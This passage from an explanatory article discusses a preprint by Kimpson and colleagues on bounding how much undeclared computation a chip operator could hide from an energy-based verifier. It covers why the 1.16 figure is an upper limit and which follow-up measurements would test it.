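Other parts of the calculation favour the operator. The formula combines the lowest energy use for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy use for undeclared work, but a real chip may be unable to reach all three at once. For example, the lowest overhead came from a cold card before any program ran, while a card doing hidden work would be warm. This approach is reasonable for a security limit because it avoids understating what an operator could hide. It also means 1.16 is an upper limit on undetected work rather than an estimate of what operators would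 achieve.

The calculation uses only total energy. If the energy used per operation can change freely from moment to moment, the shape of the power record gives no further information about the amount of computation. Real chips can change their clock speed and power only within limits, and a declared schedule would restrict them further. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who took these restrictions into account could lower the bound, but they don't estimate by how much.

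No one appears to have published a reply to the preprint or repeated its measurements. The most useful test would use an off-chip meter and chips whose clocks the researchers could control, because these would replace both the estimated voltage factor and the readings from the A100's own counter.
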